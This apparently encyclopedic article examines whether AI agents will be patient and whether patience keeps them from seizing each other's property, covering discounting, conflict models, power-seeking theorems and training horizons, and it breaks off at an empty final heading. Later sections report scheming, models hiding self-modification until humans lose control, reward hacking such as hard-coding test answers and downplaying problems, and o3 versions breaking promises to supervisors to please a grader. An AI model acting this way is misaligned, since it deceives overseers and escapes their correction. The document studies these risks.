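# Time preference of AI agents, and whether patience sustains property

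## Discounting, repeated dealings and property without an enforcer

Time preference is how much less an agent values a benefit because it comes later. Someone who would rather have $100 today than $105 in a year has a stronger time preference than someone who would wait. Economists have studied time preference since the nineteenth century, mostly to explain why some people and nations save more than others. It can also affect whether agents respect each other's property, because many of the reasons to leave another's goods alone, and some of the reasons to take them, are future consequences. The same is true of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision and may come to hold money, computing power or data. It is disputed whether training would make these agents patient, and whether patient agents with no outside enforcer would respect each other's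 holdings or seize them.

### Rates, factors and horizons

The discount rate, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which the value of a delayed benefit falls. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one period later. For a period that lasts Δ years,

δ = exp(−ρΔ).

At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit one year away has a weight, or discount factor, of exp(−0.05), about 0.951. At the same rate, the factor is 0.99986 for a day and 0.607 for a decade, so a discount factor means little unless the length of the period is known. An agent with a rate of 100 per cent a year, which is very impatient by investors' standards, still gives tomorrow a weight of 0.997. A patient agent has a low rate, and so a factor near 1 for any period of ordinary length.

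Textbooks often write the yearly factor as 1/(1 + ρ) instead. The two forms nearly agree at low rates and part company at high ones (0.50 against 0.37 at 100 per cent). Either can go into the standard model of choice over time, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937 and whose history Frederick, Loewenstein and O’Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace. An agent in this model adds up its well-being u in each period, shrinking each term by its delay:

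U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + … + δᵀu_T.

Because δ is the same in every period, discounting is exponential, and the choice between two rewards depends only on their sizes and the time between them. An agent offered $100 on one day or $110 the day after will wait for the $110 if its daily factor is above 100/110, about 0.909, whether the first date is today or a month away.

Hyperbolic discounting is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones, so an agent's choice between two rewards can reverse as they get closer. One common form gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + αt), where α sets the steepness. With α at 0.2, $100 in thirty days is worth $14.30 today and $110 in thirty-one days is worth $15.30, so the agent plans to wait. On the thirtieth day, the $110 is still a day away and worth only $91.70, so the agent takes the $100. With these numbers, its preference switches five days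 before the first payment, although it has learned nothing new. Such an agent may plan to leave a neighbour's store alone next month, but raid it when the time comes. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024) describes a close relative, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds a premium for immediate rewards to an otherwise constant discount rate. Under that form, the switch comes only when the earlier reward is available immediately.

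People's answers in experiments look more hyperbolic than exponential. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked how much money people would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, equivalent to yearly rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Frederick and colleagues also report reversals like the one above in both humans and pigeons, though these experiments typically give people the near and distant choices in one sitting, so the change of mind over time is partly inferred. Daniel Read found that people discounted less over a two-year delay than over its three eight-month parts combined, and that the rate was about the same in each part. Some of the apparent decline in rates may therefore come from how finely the experimenter divides the delay, rather than from hyperbolic discounting.

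A preference for sooner rewards can also have causes other than time preference. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will ever arrive. John Rae, the Scottish economist who began the study of the subject in 1834, thought sailors and soldiers were spendthrift because their lives were uncertain. An AI agent that expects its operator to replace it next month could behave in much the same way even if it had no time preference. An agent may also take one apple today over two tomorrow partly because, as Cheung points out, a second apple adds less satisfaction than the first.

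The time horizon, the last term T in Samuelson's sum, is the date after which outcomes do not matter to the agent at all, and it is independent of δ. An agent that does not discount but stops caring after an hour gives full weight to the fifty-ninth minute and none to the sixty-first. Another agent, which discounts at 20 per cent a year and has no end date, gives a benefit ten years away a weight of about 0.14. Judged by its discount rate, the first agent is perfectly patient, yet the threat of losing a trading partner next week would not influence it.

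### Producing, guarding and raiding

In 1906 Vilfredo Pareto wrote that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to "appropriation of goods produced by others". Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) start from this line in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* and complain that economists spent the next century studying production and exchange, usually assuming that someone enforced property rights perfectly and at no cost. Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and taking in 1954, but his work had almost no influence. Research on the subject began to grow only around 1990, led by Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman.

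These models assume anarchy, which Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines as a system whose participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. There are no courts or police, so only the parties to an agreement can enforce it. Each agent divides its effort between producing, guarding what it has and raiding, which means trying to take what another agent holds or has produced.

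In *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, Grossman (2001) models two identical agents who meet once. Each begins with a claim to the same quantity of resources. The share of its claim that an agent keeps depends on the ratio of the other's raiding effort to its own guarding effort, and on how effective a unit of raiding is against a unit of guarding. If raiding is half as effective as guarding, and resources and labour matter equally in production, Grossman's equations imply that each agent spends about 69 per cent of its effort on production, 15 per cent on guarding and 15 per cent on raiding. Each keeps two-thirds of its own claim and captures a third of the other's, so both finish with the same quantity of resources they started with, after spending nearly a third of their effort on guarding and raiding. Neither can gain by unilaterally giving up either activity.

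More productive agents can be less likely to win a conflict. In a simple model from *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005), two countries split their resources between guns and butter, and the winner of a war takes all the butter. A country that is good at making butter gives up more of it for each gun, so it arms less. If each country's chance of winning equals its share of the guns, a country four times as productive as its rival ends up with half as many guns and a one-in-three chance of winning. Skaperdas warns that the result weakens under more general assumptions about production, but he still finds a strong tendency for higher productivity to mean less power.

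Seizure is not inevitable without courts. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, finds that parties may avoid conflict even if they meet only once. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish offensive weapons from fortifications and study an outcome in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and every claim is fully secure. In Hirshleifer's account, anarchy lasts only when extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and incomes stay above what the participants need to survive.

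Without an enforcer, the difference between holding a thing and owning it is less clear than under law. Thomas Hobbes thought that without a state a thing was a man's only "for so long, as he can keep it", which describes possession. Possession becomes property, in the sense used here, when others regularly refrain from taking the thing. Grossman's similar idea of an "effective property right" means control over a resource and its fruits, whatever the legal title. He remarks that even under a modern state, locking their doors is probably the most important thing people do to secure their property.

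He also concedes that his model, in which part of every claim changes hands, does not fit most of what we observe. People leave most of each other's belongings alone most of the time, and states do the same with most borders. He offers several explanations: raiding may carry a large fixed cost, custom or law may strengthen the defender, a holder may build defences in advance that make a raid pointless, or the parties may meet repeatedly and look far enough ahead for that to matter. Patience is thus only one possible support for property, and secure holdings do not by themselves show that the agents are patient.

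### Repeated games and credible threats

A repeated game is one in which the same parties face the same choice many times. Thomas Schelling saw in 1956 that repetition can help sustain agreements nobody enforces, because cheating today destroys the trust on which later agreements depend, and those agreements can be worth more than the gain from cheating. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), also credits him with the idea that parties who will never deal again can imitate a long relationship by splitting one large bargain into instalments, so that at each step there is still something to lose. Game theorists later formalized Schelling's observation in the folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players of a repeated game can sustain any outcome that is better for each player than the worst the others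 can impose on that player.

All of this depends on threats, and a threat restrains a raider only if the raider expects the victim to carry it out. Suppose one agent can take 4 units from another, and the victim can retaliate by giving up 6 units of its own to destroy 8 of the raider's. If the raider expects retaliation, it holds off, and the victim loses nothing by planning to retaliate. Each plan is a best reply to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome. But if the raid happens anyway and the two will never meet again, retaliation would only add a loss of 6 to the 4 the victim has already lost, so a raider that can work this out takes the 4 units.

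Reinhard Selten's 1965 concept of subgame perfection rules out such bluffs. It requires each agent's plan to be a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points the plans are meant to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that a Nash equilibrium does not require this at points the plans never reach. Under subgame perfection, a threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the punisher's interest when the time came. An agent can sometimes make a threat credible by removing its alternatives, as a general does by burning the bridges behind his troops.

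Repeated raids can also give the victim a reason to strike back. Suppose the raider returns every year unless the victim strikes back, and one reprisal ends the raids for good (a generous assumption that simplifies the calculation). The victim loses 6 units today if it strikes back, or 4 a year from next year on if it doesn't. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, those later losses are worth 76 units today, so it strikes back. With a factor of 0.3, they are worth about 1.7, so it puts up with the raids. Deterrence therefore depends on the victim's patience as well as the raider's, because even a patient raider has no reprisal to fear if the victim is too impatient to strike back.

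The calculation also holds only if the victim can still fight after the raid. A raid is decisive if its success would permanently remove the victim's power to retaliate, and the threat of later punishment does not deter such a raid.

### Two separate questions

How patient trained agents will be depends on what goals training produces and how far ahead those goals reach. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom support the view that agents will be patient. They argue that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, and much of the value of such means comes later. This argument is known as instrumental convergence. The opposing view relies on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between goals that stop at the end of an episode (the period over which training counts a model's reward)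 and goals that extend past it.

Patience affects property through incentives, whatever made the agents patient. In *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights*, Muthoo (2002) argues that patience protects possession. In his model, two players repeatedly work and then decide whether to fight over the output, with no final round. Each player's right to what it produces can be self-enforcing once both discount factors exceed critical values. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, reach the opposite conclusion, that patience can lead to fighting. A fight can change the adversaries' positions well into the future in a way that a series of short-term settlements cannot, so a party that cares enough about the future may choose to fight.

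Answering the question about training doesn't answer the one about incentives, or vice versa. If a language model in an experiment prefers a large later reward to a small early one, that is evidence about its patience but not about whether it would raid. A patient model could either raid or refrain, and so could an impatient one.

| | If patience protects possession | If patience encourages seizure |
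|---|---|---|
| **Agents are patient** | Fear of later losses keeps agents from raiding | Agents raid to gain a lasting advantage |
| **Agents are impatient** | Later punishment deters little, and agents raid | A lasting advantage attracts little, and agents settle |

In the last of these cases, impatient agents keep the peace. Skaperdas lists several reasons for adversaries to settle that don't depend on the future, including that war destroys part of what they are fighting over and that its outcome is uncertain, which matters to anyone who is risk-averse. An agent that considers only the present round gives full weight to this destruction and risk, but it ignores most of what it could gain by crippling a rival, because those gains would come in later rounds.

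## The case that trained agents will be patient

There are three separate arguments that AI agents will be patient. The first is that nearly every goal requires certain means, many of which take time to produce benefits. The second is that anything able to plan for the distant future will usually care about it too. The third is that even if training produces both patient and impatient agents, the patient ones may end up with most of the property by saving and trading.

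### Resources and survival as means

Omohundro made the case for instrumental convergence in 2008, and Bostrom did so in a 2014 book. Bostrom's list of means that are useful for many different goals includes acquiring resources, self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement and better technology. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of π will calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off.

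An agent that acquires the computers gives up some digits today in return for more later, and the patience this requires depends on the return. If the agent can double its resources in a month, waiting is worthwhile at any discount rate below about 830 per cent a year (12 × ln 2), so even an agent that any human investor would call reckless would save. Where resources grow this quickly, agents need very little patience to behave like long-term planners, so the argument is stronger than it first looks.

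Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of the claim. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states, each with a reward, and a set of actions that move the agent between states. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most discounted reward. To avoid guessing which rewards an agent will have, they take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle it in every possible way, and count the shuffles in which one action is better than another. An action tends to be optimal if it is better in at least as many shuffles as it is worse, whatever the original assignment.

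A small decision tree shows what the discount factor does. Suppose an agent can go left, to a state where it stays for good, or right, to a workshop. From the workshop it moves on, one period later, to whichever of three further states has the highest reward, and stays there. Each state's reward per period is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. As a weighted average per period, going left is worth L, the reward of the left-hand state, and going right is worth

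(1 − δ)W + δM,

where W is the workshop's reward and M is the highest of the other three. Because L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that right beats left is simply the average value of going right. W averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, which gives a chance of 1/2 + δ/4. Gathering resources may also bring no reward in itself. If the workshop pays nothing, the chance is 3δ/4.

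| Chance that going right is optimal | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop pays like any other state | 52.5% | 74.8% |
| Workshop pays nothing | 7.5% | 74.3% |

The patient agent goes right about three times in four, and a period without pay hardly changes that. The impatient agent goes left and right about equally often when the workshop pays, and nearly always goes left when it doesn't.

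The theorems follow a similar pattern. Turner and colleagues observe that an agent with a discount factor of 0 looks only at the next state's reward, so neither branch has an advantage if all rewards come from the same distribution. They prove one result for every discount factor: keeping options open tends to be optimal if the larger branch contains an exact copy of the smaller one. But they call the symmetries this needs "hard-to-satisfy". Their broader theorems, including the one on avoiding shutdown, apply at a factor of exactly 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future and any rewards it misses on the way to a state don't matter. In Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to a single final screen, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other outcomes, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids dying at once.

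*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that, in a toy environment from the earlier paper, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffles, up from at least half. For discount factors just below 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

All these results assume a particular discount factor. They describe what an optimal agent would do at a given level of patience, but not which level training produces, so citing them as evidence that agents will be patient would be circular. Turner and colleagues add that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than arbitrary ones.

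### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow disputes an earlier step in the argument, the inference that an agent would rationally pursue resources because they would be useful. Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which might help with many projects but would take more time than the money is worth. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop to acquire better technology or more resources, because that would delay the milk.

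Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. In more complex decisions, it has three weak biases: towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources and concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false".

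The bias towards further choices looks like a form of patience. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it waits on the first day nine times in ten. But the random desires in this model include no systematic preference for earlier prizes. If the prizes' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the agent has a daily discount factor of 0.5, it takes the first prize about 73 per cent of the time. So even the part of instrumental convergence that survives Gallow's criticism depends on how patient the agent already is.

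Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who defend the wider worry about AI, partly accept the criticism in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They agree that researchers are still investigating exactly how strong convergence arguments are. They also distinguish wanting power from wanting it enough to destroy everyone else, since states seek power without destroying all their competitors.

### Planning ahead and caring about the result

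Contributors to AI safety forums have argued over whether a capable planner could also be strongly impatient. Some think that skill at achieving outcomes is general, so a system able to reason about distant outcomes will nearly always pursue some of them. They add that nobody knows how to train a system to reason about such outcomes without also caring about them. Their opponents cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and imagine a machine that would take one paperclip now over a hundred in a minute. The first group concedes that such a machine is possible but calls it very unnatural.

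That concession leaves a dispute about likelihood, which neither side has measured. A system can predict outcomes without preferring any of them, as a weather model does. An agent built to act is a harder case because it needs some goal, and the goals it acquires may depend on how long a stretch of activity its training rewarded.

Capable agents can also look patient without being so. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) points out that an agent that can borrow and lend at a given interest rate will discount money at that rate. Suppose interest is 5 per cent and the agent can have $100 now or $110 in a year. Even if its own discount rate is 100 per cent, it should choose the $110, borrow $104.76 against it and spend that today. Its choice reflects the interest rate rather than its time preference. Borrowing this way requires a lender who expects repayment.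 Without courts, the lender would have to rely on the borrower's wish for future loans, and an impatient borrower gives future loans little weight.

### Agents that can change their own preferences

An agent that can edit its own preferences is a test of whether intelligence leads to patience. If impatience were a defect, like a mistake in arithmetic, a capable agent would fix it.

However intelligent it is, an exponential discounter has no reason of its own to regard its impatience as a defect and correct it. If an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.5 raised the factor to 0.99, it would turn down 10 units today for 11 tomorrow. But the agent has to decide whether to make the change before its factor rises. At its current factor, 11 units tomorrow are worth 5.5 today, so it would count the change as a loss of 4.5 units. The same is true of later dates, because exponential discounting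 keeps the relative weight of any two dates fixed as they approach.

Other agents can give an agent a reason to change its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that is open to blackmail and gains by visibly rewriting itself to dislike giving in, an exception Omohundro had also allowed. The same reasoning applies to the earlier victim, which lost 4 units a year to a raider and was too impatient, at a yearly discount factor of 0.3, to strike back. If it visibly raised its factor to 0.95, the raider would expect retaliation and stay away. Even at the old factor, avoiding the raids is worth 5.7 units to the victim, 4 of them this year. But the victim could get the same protection by binding itself to retaliate, without becoming more patient about anything else.

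Hyperbolic discounters have a reason to change even when they are alone, because they can reverse their own plans. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, an agent gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + t). On Monday it would rather have 30 units on Wednesday than 16 on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes it takes the 16. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this conflict in the 1950s. An agent that foresees the conflict can bind its later self or choose only plans that its later self will follow.

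A program might rewrite the preference, which people mostly can't do. Miller and Yampolskiy's fix changes the weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the rewrite, here in days. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 has a weight of 1/2 and the 30 has a weight of 1/3. These are the same weights as on Monday, so the agent waits for the 30.

This repair makes the agent more patient as it ages. On the day of the rewrite, it gives tomorrow half the weight of today. A year later it gives tomorrow 366/367, or 0.997, of the weight of today, and after ten years it gives a benefit one year away about 91 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Without the rewrite, it would always give tomorrow half the weight of today.

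This seems to me the best developed of the arguments that intelligent agents will be patient, but it depends on the discount curve flattening at long delays.

Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the same rewrite removes the extra weight on immediate rewards but leaves the constant discount rate as high as before. An agent that always cares only about the coming hour would do even worse. If it bound its later selves, it would make them care only about that same hour, and once the hour passed, nothing would matter to it.

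Miller and Yampolskiy expect inconsistent preferences to be common in AI, because most mathematical forms of discounting produce them. But training need not pick among those forms at random. Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an agent might not correct an inconsistency. Its makers may have blocked it from changing its preferences, or it may hide its ability to change them until humans no longer control it. It might also constrain its later self by other means, such as leaving it with less intelligence or fewer resources.

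All these predictions assume that an agent judges a rewrite by its present preferences. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions for this: the agent evaluates future scenarios with its current utility function, it foresees how the rewrite would affect its behaviour, and its reward function does not favour the rewrite. Some common training methods produce agents that fail these conditions. Model-free agents, which learn what to do without a model of the future, fail the first, and agents trained by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, fail the second.

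In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow had found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it has not failed to take the means to any goal it has. A LessWrong commenter replied that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values anyway, since humans roughly do this and current AIs seem to do it a bit too. If Southan and colleagues are right, rationality does not require a patient agent to stay patient or an impatient one to stay impatient.

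### Selection through saving

Selection could favour patience even if training did not. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) derived this outcome for households with different constant discount rates. Mitra and Sorger's *On Ramsey's Conjecture* (2013) proved that, in an economy with finitely many households and no borrowing, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

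Suppose two savers start with 100 units each and earn 5 per cent a year. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, each does best by spending a yearly share of wealth equal to their discount rate. The patient saver, with a discount rate of 2 per cent, therefore grows richer by 3 per cent a year, while the impatient one, with a rate of 8 per cent, grows poorer by 3 per cent. After fifty years they have 448 and 22 units, so the patient saver owns 95 per cent of the total.

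A higher return would not change the split, because the ratio of the two fortunes grows at the difference between the discount rates. At a return of 20 per cent, the impatient saver would multiply its wealth four hundredfold in fifty years and still end up with 5 per cent of the total. The patient saver would own 95 per cent of the total in three years if its rival had a discount rate of 100 per cent, but would need almost three centuries if the rival's rate were 3 per cent. Selection through saving could therefore remove extreme impatience quickly while leaving moderate differences in place for a long time.

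In Ramsey's economy the return also falls as capital accumulates, until it is just high enough to keep the most patient household from running down its wealth. But Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* finds that less patient agents may also hold capital in the long run if new agents keep entering with no wealth, as newly released AI agents might.

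Markets in risky assets reward accuracy as well as patience. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study complete markets, in which traders can insure against or bet on every event. They show that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives there. Their related paper *The Market Organism* (2006) gives each trader a survival index,

s = ln δ − I,

where I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities and is zero if they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes, in the sense that its consumption falls towards zero.

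Suppose a fair coin decides who gets paid each year. One trader has a discount factor of 0.98 but thinks heads comes up 60 per cent of the time, and another has a factor of 0.95 and knows the coin is fair. Their indices are −0.041 and −0.051, so the patient trader survives despite its mistake and the other vanishes. If the patient trader put the chance of heads at 65 per cent, its index would be −0.067 and it would vanish instead.

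The result can fail if total resources grow too quickly, as they might in an AI-driven boom, or if markets are incomplete, as they would be if agents could not insure against being shut down. Massari finds that attitudes to risk also affect survival in large economies, but not in small ones.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply similar reasoning to an economy that AI has fully automated. Until now, they argue, accumulation has corrected itself, because more machines per worker lower the return on machines and raise wages. Once machines no longer need workers, that correction stops. They expect nearly everything to go eventually to those who start out richest, are most patient or save as if they were, and commit themselves to keep saving that way. These owners would also invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Steep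 taxes on capital or a minimum spending rate could stop the process. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that it is extreme to assume the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus what savers require for waiting.

Trammell and Patel mainly consider human owners, who own AIs and take advice from them. An AI agent that invests for a patient owner may save a great deal whatever its own time preference, so patient capital doesn't require patient agents. Selection would act on the agents only if they owned wealth or decided how much of their owners' wealth to spend. One reader of the essay replied that AIs will probably end up owning the capital, because they will be better informed than people during a rapid transition.

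These models also assume that savers keep what they save, which is uncertain without an enforcer. An agent that saves while its neighbours arm may lose its savings to them, much as the more productive country in Skaperdas's model is more likely to lose a war. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson raises a related doubt about Trammell and Patel's forecast, suggesting that today's property law might not survive an AI powerful enough to do everything.

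## The case that agents will have short horizons or no fixed time preference

Developers train AI agents largely by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nothing that happens after scoring affects the adjustment. If a coding agent leaves a mess that takes someone a week to clear up next month, its score is the same unless the grader looks for the mess. Training like this could produce agents that care about the present task and nothing later. Alternatively, a language model may have no time preference of its own and take on that of its user or of the role it is playing.

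### The training discount, the episode and the goal

The designer of a reinforcement-learning algorithm usually chooses a discount parameter, written γ. It has the same mathematical form as an agent's discount factor, but it describes how the algorithm assigns credit, and the trained agent may value things quite differently. The algorithm strengthens each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, shrunk by delay:

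Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The subscripts count steps, and a step may be one word of output, one click or one day's work. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of about 0.007. That reward is a little over eight minutes away if each step takes a second, and well over a year away if each takes a day.

Training usually doesn't discount a language model's rewards within a task. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the standard practice of giving a single reward at the end of the episode, so that every action in it has the same return. A model whose values copied this would be perfectly patient until the episode ended and indifferent to everything after it.

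γ also does not determine how long an episode is. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes what a developer calls an episode, such as a game of chess, from the period over which training actually pushes the model to do well. In his example, an agent can take 1 unit for itself each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. The developer calls each day an episode and sets the algorithm to ignore later days. Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents in a game of this kind. Policy gradients, a family of methods that strengthen whatever scored well, produced agents that took the unit. Some agents trained by Q-learning gave almost 90 per cent of the time, although their algorithm also ignored later days. Q-learning rates an action by the average reward that has come with it. Once an agent has given several days in a row, it has usually also received a gift from the day before on the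 days it gives, and the algorithm credits that gift to giving.

Developers can lengthen an episode by accident in other ways. Suppose a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and the developer keeps whichever does best in the last game. Then an agent that sacrifices early games to improve its chances in the last one has an advantage, even if the training algorithm treats every game separately.

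A model trained in short episodes could learn either a short-term or a long-term goal. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded for the gold coins it gathers in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, or coins over all time. If both versions gather 100 coins in every training run, training favours neither. But if there is also a mine that takes a minute to start and yields 1,000 coins the next day, the version with the longer goal starts the mine and finishes the episode with 90 coins, so training pushes against it. Which goal survives may therefore depend on whether the training tasks include something like the mine.

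### Whether goals stop when the episode does

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect goals that extend past the episode. The simplest is that goals have no time limit by default. A model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still care in the sixth minute whether anyone solves it, and developers may not know how to do the extra work of making it indifferent. The model may also measure time in clicks or words of output. A budget of 100 clicks could last two minutes in a simulator and two days with a user who is slow to reply, so a goal that fits within the episode during training may extend past any comparable period after training.

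A model might also acquire long-term goals through reflection. It might begin with a mix of habits and impulses that work well enough in training, then try to make sense of them and decide that it really wants as many coins as possible, for ever. Some people have come to care about the very distant future in roughly this way, though evolution never selected for consequences a trillion years off. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this comparison because many reflective people settle on short-term goals. He also worries that AI safety researchers, many of whom care about the distant future, will assume that any rational mind would end up agreeing with them.

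Training does not directly reward a model for caring about later consequences, and it discourages sacrificing reward for them. A model given five minutes to work on a problem would score poorly if it spent them writing an open letter urging the world to solve it within a century. Developers can deliberately add opportunities to give up reward for later gains, and train against any model that takes them. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand might pass up these opportunities because a low score would lead the training algorithm to change its goal, and the changed model would do less to achieve the original goal in the long run. The model would then behave exactly like one that cares only about the training episode. Carlsmith calls this scheming when the model seeks a high score in order to gain power later.

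Training could also lengthen a goal's time horizon because the longer horizon leads to higher scores. Suppose a model's curiosity distracts it from its task. If that curiosity extended far into the future, the model would have a reason to work hard now so that training wouldn't change the curiosity. But training changes a model in tiny steps, and curiosity that extends only slightly further may not raise the model's score. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It is hard to imagine a tiny change to the strength of the man's synapses that would make him plan for the next million years. Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, since training in high-dimensional spaces often finds unexpected paths.

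Developers may also want agents to have long-term goals. A company could reward an agent each day for actions that seem likely to raise profits over ten years. If the company's judges are good enough, an agent that aims at long-term profit may score highest, even though each reward arrives on the same day as the action. Companies have an obvious reason to instill such goals deliberately in this way.

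An agent's ability to work for a long time is weak evidence of whether its goals extend beyond each assignment. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, imagines a future agent that works on its own for weeks, although only a tiny part of its training consisted of week-long tasks. It learned on puzzles and short coding problems, and the skill carried over to longer work. Its goals might also have come to cover longer periods, or they might still end with each assignment.

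### What training seems to favour

After a great deal of reinforcement learning, models may pursue reward itself or the grader's approval. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AIs that try to score well by writing expected test answers directly into their code, training on the test set and playing down problems. A model whose final goal was a high score on the current episode would have a time horizon that ended with the episode.

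In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version also sided more with the grader on trivial matters of coding style,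 on average across 14 evaluations. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning.

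A larger difficulty for time preference is that the experiment by Højmark and colleagues shows what the late model responds to, but not how far ahead it looks. A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and a model with either motive would break the promise.

Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could distinguish a model that cares only about this episode's reward from one with plans for later. Developers give the model full control of its own training in a sealed environment, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about this episode's reward should do so, even if it knows that developers will then refuse to deploy it, while a model with plans for later should decline. The test's weakness is that the model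 may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves.

Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect models with short horizons. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, which is to seek a high score only as long as doing so serves its long-term goal. If the model never uses that condition during training, the condition may disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks high scores. Nobody has yet shown how strongly training tends to remove unused reasoning.

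Several researchers have tried to turn such arguments into measurements. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model in which only the quality of an action was rewarded. A second, unrewarded trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The changes followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with success. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The hypothesis rests on another toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still prevail if the tasks are varied enough.

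The same reasoning applies to patience. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a long task begin with careful preparation, and these score 0.6 on average while the rest score 0.4. If the algorithm repeated attempts in proportion to their scores, the share with preparation would rise from 50 to 60 per cent in a single round. Training on long tasks would favour looking ahead, but only up to the point where the task is scored. Concern for what happens afterwards could still spread if it tended to accompany good preparation. If no attempt displayed that concern, training could not change how common it was.

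### Building in a short horizon

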